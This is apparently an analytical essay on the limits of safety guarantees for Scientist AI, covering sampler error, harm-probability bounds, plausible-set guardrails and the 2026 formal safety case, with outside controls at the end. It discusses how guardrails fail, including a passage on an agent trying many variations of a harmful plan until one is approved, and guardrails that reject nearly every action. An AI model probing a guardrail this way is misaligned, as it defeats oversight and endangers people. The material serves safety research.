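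The first two premises are sound for a well-defined prior and likelihood, but the third doesn't follow from them. They describe where training should end, and a network that converges in the limit can still make no visible progress in any training run that a developer could realistically complete. In the two-region example, a sampler that trains on its own draws corrects B's probability at a rate roughly proportional to that probability. With exact average gradients and a fixed learning rate, recovering B from 10⁻¹² would take about 400,000 times as long as recovering it from 10⁻⁶.

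An error in the world model also carries over to the inference machine. If the world model never generates a theory from B, none of the synthetic examples will come from B, and training the inference machine for longer will only make it reproduce the wrong average more accurately.

### Missed theories and computational uncertainty

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that training can miss theories. It compares training to a visually impaired person searching for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Reasoning from the mountains already found may suggest where to look next, but the searcher can't be sure of finding them all without visiting every spot on the map. The paper adds that human science is provisional for the same reason.

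The paper separates this problem from a milder one, in which the network has found roughly the right theory but has some details wrong. For the milder problem, it proposes confidence intervals around the predicted probabilities and a stricter threshold wherever the interval is wide. It calls this doubt "computational uncertainty" because more computation would reduce it even without new data. Elsewhere the paper suggests more loosely that confidence intervals and guardrails can control any unexpected behaviour that remains because computation is finite. That is too optimistic if it includes behaviour caused by missed theories.

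To see why, suppose the objects in the two-region example are theories about the world. Theories in B predict that a proposed action will certainly cause harm, and theories in A predict that it will cause none. The true posterior probability of harm is 0.1, but the sampler's estimate is 0.000001. A useful interval would have to extend from 0.000001 to 0.1.

Several ways of computing an interval fail here. If several networks have all missed B, the spread of their answers will be tiny. A second network trained to predict the first one's errors needs examples with known answers. When those answers come from theories the sampler has already found, the measured errors are close to zero, and so are the predicted ones.

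Calibrating the interval on simulated data would help only if lost regions were common in the simulations. It is also impractical. Scientist AI learns from one enormous record of the real world, so calibration would require repeating its training on thousands of simulated records of that size.

A developer could widen every interval to allow for a missing tenth of the posterior. But the upper limit on the probability of harm would then be at least 10 per cent for every action, and a guardrail with a 1 per cent threshold would reject every action.

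### The error in a harm probability

Write p(H) for the probability of harm under the exact posterior and q(H) for the same average over the sampler's theories. Then

p(H) − q(H) = Σ (p(x) − q(x)) · h(x) ≤ Σ max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = TV.

The inequality holds because h(x) lies between 0 and 1, so each term is largest when h is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 everywhere else. Exchanging p and q gives the same limit in the other direction, so the error in a harm probability is at most TV. In the two-region example, the error equals TV because the theories the sampler has lost are exactly the ones that predict harm. If the network's values of h(x) are also wrong, their maximum error adds to the limit.

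This makes TV a good measure for moderate risks. A TV of 0.01 hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether a risk is nearer 30 per cent or 60 per cent. For a harm bound of 10⁻⁶ it is useless. Suppose the developer allows half of that millionth for the harm the sampler reports and half for its error. TV must then be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the checks from earlier sections would have to give results like these:

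| Check | What it would have to show |
|---|---|
| Loss on every building sequence | No log ratio larger than 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lower and upper bounds on log Z | A gap of at most 10⁻¹² nats |
| True effective sample size | At most one part in a trillion below 100% |
| Average of max(0, 1 − w/Z) | No term above 10⁻⁷ in ten million draws, with Z correct to one part in ten million |
| Draws from both sampler and target | 30 million of each, with no log ratio larger than 10⁻⁷ |

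Ten million draws are practical, but the required precision is not. Computers often store a network's log probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which are about 0.00006 apart near −1,000, so rounding alone would break the first requirement for a long text. The fourth row requires log Z to within a ten-millionth of a nat, while Grosse and colleagues considered one nat accurate enough for comparing statistical models. The last row requires exact draws from the posterior, and anyone who had those could estimate the harm directly.

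A small upper bound on the probability of harm from one action can also allow a large probability of harm over many actions. If each of a million actions has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent.

### Draws without harm

A simpler check is to draw many theories from the sampler and see whether any of them predicts harm. If each draw has probability r of predicting harm, the chance that none of N draws does is (1 − r)^N. This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/N, so if none of the N draws predicts harm, one can be 95 per cent confident that r is below about 3/N. Supporting a bound of 10⁻⁶ therefore requires about three million draws, none of which predicts harm.

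The bound applies to q(H), the sampler's probability of harm. The posterior's probability of harm can be higher by as much as the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. With 30,000 draws from the two-region sampler, there is a 97 per cent chance that none predicts harm. The checker would then report that the harm rate is below 0.0001, a bound that is a thousand times too low.

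Three million draws would include about three theories from B, and importance weights would bring the estimate close to the correct 10 per cent. But if the sampler gave B a probability of 10⁻¹², all three million draws would almost certainly come from A.

There is a less demanding route to a harm bound, because only underestimates are dangerous. Suppose that no theory that predicts harm is more than M times as probable under the posterior as under the sampler. Multiplying p(x) ≤ M · q(x) by h(x) and adding up gives

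p(H) ≤ M · q(H).

With M = 2, six million harmless draws would support a bound of 10⁻⁶, even if the sampler were badly wrong about everything else. An M of 2 is compatible with a TV of up to 0.5, so the sampler could be about a million times less accurate than the table requires. Lei and colleagues' argument implies that M is at most 2 if every building sequence has a log ratio between −0.35 and 0.35. This is hard to verify for every sequence because M depends on harmful theories that the draws don't contain. In the two-region example, M is 100,000.

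### Cautious bounds over plausible theories

The posterior average probability of harm can also be lower than the true probability. If the correct theory has a posterior probability of 0.1 and predicts certain harm, and the other theories predict none, the average is 0.1 although the true probability is 1. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, therefore look for bounds on the probability of harm under the true theory. They use the prediction of the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

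Their first result assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true theory. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm will predict at least as much harm as the true theory does. The theorem proves that a finite number of observations is enough but doesn't give that number, so a user can't tell whether a data set is large enough.

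The second result does not assume independence, so it is more realistic for a system that acts and learns. As data come in, one divided by the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For example, with a prior of 1 per cent and δ = 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95 per cent chance of never falling below 0.05 per cent.

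The guardrail then ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this plausible set at all times. While the true theory is in the set, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is an upper bound on the true harm probability.

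Both results require a countable, possibly infinite, list of theories that includes the true one with nonzero prior probability. They also require the posterior itself, which Bengio and colleagues could compute exactly in their experiment because there were only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible theories. An agent chose among ten slot machines, each described by ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden set of features determined the rewards. A machine exploded if its reward was too high, which ended the episode. The guardrail with the plausible set caused few explosions when α was close to zero, but it rejected almost every action. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and usually underestimated the risk of the dangerous actions. Since each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, the guarantee is empty unless α is below about 0.001, and 95 per cent confidence requires an α below 0.00005.

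Theories with longer descriptions require a much smaller α. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ for a theory whose description takes L bits. Even a 100-bit theory, about a dozen characters of text, would need an α below 4 × 10⁻³² for 95 per cent confidence. A set that inclusive would probably contain some theory under which almost any action is harmful. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems.

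### The plausible set with an imperfect sampler

Suppose each region in the two-region example contains a single theory and α is 0.01. Under the exact posterior, B's theory has 10 per cent of the probability, so it belongs in the plausible set. It predicts certain harm, so the guardrail rejects the action. A program that uses the sampler's probabilities gives B's theory one millionth and leaves it out of the set. The cautious maximum then excludes B's prediction of harm, and the program approves the action.

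The program can avoid part of this problem by using rewards instead of the sampler's frequencies. Membership in the set depends only on ratios of posterior probabilities, so Z cancels and the program needs only prior times likelihood. After B's theory has appeared once, the program can compute its reward and include it. Overlooking some higher-ranked theories does not cause the program to exclude any theory it has found, because it makes the combined probability too small and the set too large. The bound fails only if the search never finds a theory that is both plausible and more pessimistic than the rest.

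This is an advantage over the posterior average, which requires sampling B at the right frequency. But the search has to reach very improbable theories. Even an exact sampler needs about three billion draws for a 95 per cent chance of producing a theory with a posterior probability of 10⁻⁹, and one with a probability near 10⁻³² would in practice never come up. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

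They suggest sampling theories at a low or gradually falling temperature, which concentrates the draws on theories with high posterior probability. For a harm bound, it may be better to use R(x) · h(x) as the reward, since this is the product that their first result maximizes. In the two-region example, a sampler for this target would draw only from B, even if B held just a millionth of the posterior. The target's normalizing constant divided by Z equals the probability of harm. If the sampler finds only some of the harmful theories, the estimate is too low, so this search can prove that an action is dangerous but not that it is safe.

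### Known theories and extra computation

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mainly addresses missed theories by giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed. The network can then compute each one's prior and likelihood, so it won't miss a theory that is already in a textbook. This should help a great deal with familiar hazards. If B contains a known theory, adding that theory to the training examples produces a large loss that the developer will notice. The paper does not claim that this will uncover better theories that nobody has proposed. Such theories matter most when an AI system proposes something new, such as an unfamiliar compound, whose dangers may not appear in any textbook.

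The second remedy is to use more computation on each question. Bengio and colleagues describe an Explainer, a network that proposes statements relevant to the question, such as a mechanism by which an action might cause harm. The Predictor, their 2026 name for the network that answers probability questions, then estimates how probable those statements are, and the system averages over several sets of them. If the Explainer proposes B's mechanism once in a million attempts, a hundred attempts will almost certainly miss it. If a prompt asking how the action could go wrong raises that rate to once in a hundred, 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

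After finding the mechanism, the system also has to give it the right probability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the likelihood of the data under a theory may be too hard to compute, in which case the inference machine has to estimate it. When a theory's predictions take a lot of computation, the estimate tends to be too low, and the theory loses posterior probability. The paper presents this partly as a benefit, since it explains why a chemist uses chemistry and not the equations of quantum physics.

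Every check based on importance weights assumes that someone can compute R(x), so errors in the computed likelihoods are a serious complication for a checker. If the inference machine underestimates the likelihoods in B by a factor of about 110,000, B gets one millionth of the total computed reward. When a sampler matches these rewards perfectly, the loss is zero, the weights are equal and the bounds on log Z agree, but the true probability of harm is still 0.1. Even giving the network B's theory would not reveal the error. This kind of error seems especially likely for a hazard that works through a long and complicated chain of events.

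### The formal safety case of 2026

In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit that develops Scientist AI, published a more formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes it as a new mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. In the paper, Bengio and colleagues assume that the network converges to the posterior, in the sense that errors above a shrinking limit become ever rarer among the questions that come up in use. They leave measuring the computational uncertainty to future work.

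From this assumption they derive "epistemic caution": the network rarely gives a confident answer when the exact posterior does not support one. At a level of 0.05, for example, a failure is an answer below 0.025 when the correct probability is above 0.05. The two-region sampler's answer of one in a million is such a failure. Failures are rare because each involves an error of more than 0.025, and the assumption makes errors of that size rare. The proof gives no way to tell how rare they are after a given amount of training.

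The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* goes further and says that when such a system expresses high confidence, "we can trust it". That holds for a converged network, but not for one that has lost B. The 2026 paper is more careful, since its definition of honesty rules out answers chosen for their effects but explicitly allows for mistakes, including those caused by limited computation.

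A low error rate on typical questions may also give little assurance when another AI system chooses the questions. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand. An agent that tries 1,000 independent variations of a harmful plan has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues asked how to make sure that an agent has not learned to find such loopholes.

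The safety case recommends a margin for decisions near a threshold. If the network's error is at most d and its answer is below the threshold minus d, then the correct probability is below the threshold. This is valid, but a threshold of 10⁻⁶ requires a d below 10⁻⁶, and somebody has to establish that error bound without knowing the posterior.

Small absolute errors matter even more for the guardrail in this paper, because it compares the log odds of harm when the system releases an answer with the log odds when it withholds the answer. If the probability of harm is one in a million when the system withholds the answer, and the theories in B predict harm when the system releases it, the true log odds rise by 11.6. The two-region sampler's estimate would show no rise. An absolute error of 0.0001 could hide a log-odds increase of 4.6, which corresponds to the probability of harm rising from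 one in a million to about one in ten thousand.

The paper's central theorem addresses a different danger, which is that training might produce a network whose errors happen to support a harmful plan. A network counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log odds of harm, as the exact posterior judges them, by more than a set limit. The theorem states that

probability of a dangerous network ≤ C · R.

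R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Tests can refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks, but they can't certify that it is small.

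The argument for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, harm requires a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1 per cent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

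Lost theories are a strong reason to doubt that the errors are independent. Suppose the danger lies in a single psychological mechanism, such as the way constant flattery makes people dependent, and the network has lost every theory that includes it. The network will then misjudge all 10,000 exchanges for the same reason. If one training run in a hundred loses that mechanism, the chance of misjudging them all is about 1 per cent, even without a hidden goal to coordinate the mistakes. The paper puts harm from "uncoordinated mistakes due to lack of data or compute" outside its scope, but mistakes with a shared cause look coordinated from the outside. Its appendix does allow for something like this, warning that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalizes. When a sampler trains on its own draws, the training loss barely penalizes dropping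 B.

The appendix contains a simpler result for readers who doubt the central theorem. In the limit of unlimited computation, the network's guardrail is as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. This result depends directly on convergence.

### Critics and outside controls

Some critics focus on other assumptions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* praises the 2024 bounds as a precise and honest first step, and identifies two of their requirements as open problems, namely that the true theory be on the list and that the list be countable. It adds that no theorem about training can prevent someone from building an agent around the predictor. Solving the first two problems would not remove the need to check the sampler.

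*AI and World Models* (2026) contrasts Scientist AI with an "Engineer AI" that would produce symbolic proofs of safety, which ordinary software can check step by step. Verifying a chain of Bayesian inference instead requires integrating over many variables. The paper proposes doing this by Monte Carlo integration and comparing the results under different changes of variables. This comparison can expose numerical errors, but not errors that arise because all the calculations start from the same incomplete set of theories. A proof has no sampling error, but the paper points out that it also depends on a model of the world.

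Others would rely less on the estimate. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component alongside independent verification and operational controls. If an AI system proposes to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates the benefits, harms and uncertainty. Explicit criteria then determine whether the patch is installed, needs more checks or human approval, or is replaced by a safer alternative. A reviewer who knows about a theory that the network has lost could stop a harmful patch. But if only patches with a high estimated risk go to the reviewer, a harmful patch with an estimated risk of one in a million will be installed without review. Also reviewing a random sample of approved patches would give the reviewer some chance of catching it.
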